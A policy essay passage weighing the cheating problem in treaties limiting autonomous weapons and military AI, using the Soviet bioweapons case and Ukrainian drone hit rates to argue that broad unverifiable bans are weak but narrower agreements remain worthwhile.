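The strongest argument against a treaty is that only honest countries would obey it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned the programme's true size only when scientists defected years later. Software would be easier to hide than those laboratories. Courts, legislators and journalists might also expose cheating in an open country, so a treaty would constrain the United States more than China or Russia.

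Cheating could also give a country an advantage very quickly. Suppose two armies each send 1,000 drones into heavy jamming, and 15 percent hit their targets for the army that kept the agreement, against 75 percent for the army that broke it. Ukrainian interviewees described roughly this difference to CSIS. The army that cheated would score 750 hits to the other's 150. A country that discovered the breach on the first day of a war would have no time to catch up.

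This example overstates the danger, however, because those Ukrainian hit rates came mostly from drones that steer themselves after a pilot has chosen the target. A ban on autonomous weapons could allow such drones, and then the army that obeyed it could use them too. An army that cheated would gain an advantage only where nobody could pick a target before losing contact with the drone. That advantage could still matter a great deal in a war over the open sea, where a drone may have to search for hours.

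Supporters of limits can add that a secret mode is hard to use well. Soldiers have to train with a weapon to rely on it, and the more of them who train, the greater the chance that one will talk or that a satellite will observe an exercise. If a country that cheats skips training to avoid that risk, its crews will first discover the system's faults in combat, as Patriot crews did in 2003. A country that complies can protect itself by continuing research, building defences against drones and keeping the right to withdraw. The United States similarly gave up its biological weapons in 1969 partly because its nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, so the Soviet violation, though enormous, did not leave it defenceless.

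Without a treaty, a country that would have cheated on one can develop and deploy the same weapons openly. An imperfect treaty makes the honest side worse off only if that side gives up something it would have needed and cannot restore in time. This risk is a good reason to reject a broad ban on military AI that nobody can verify, but a poor one to reject an incident channel or a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons.
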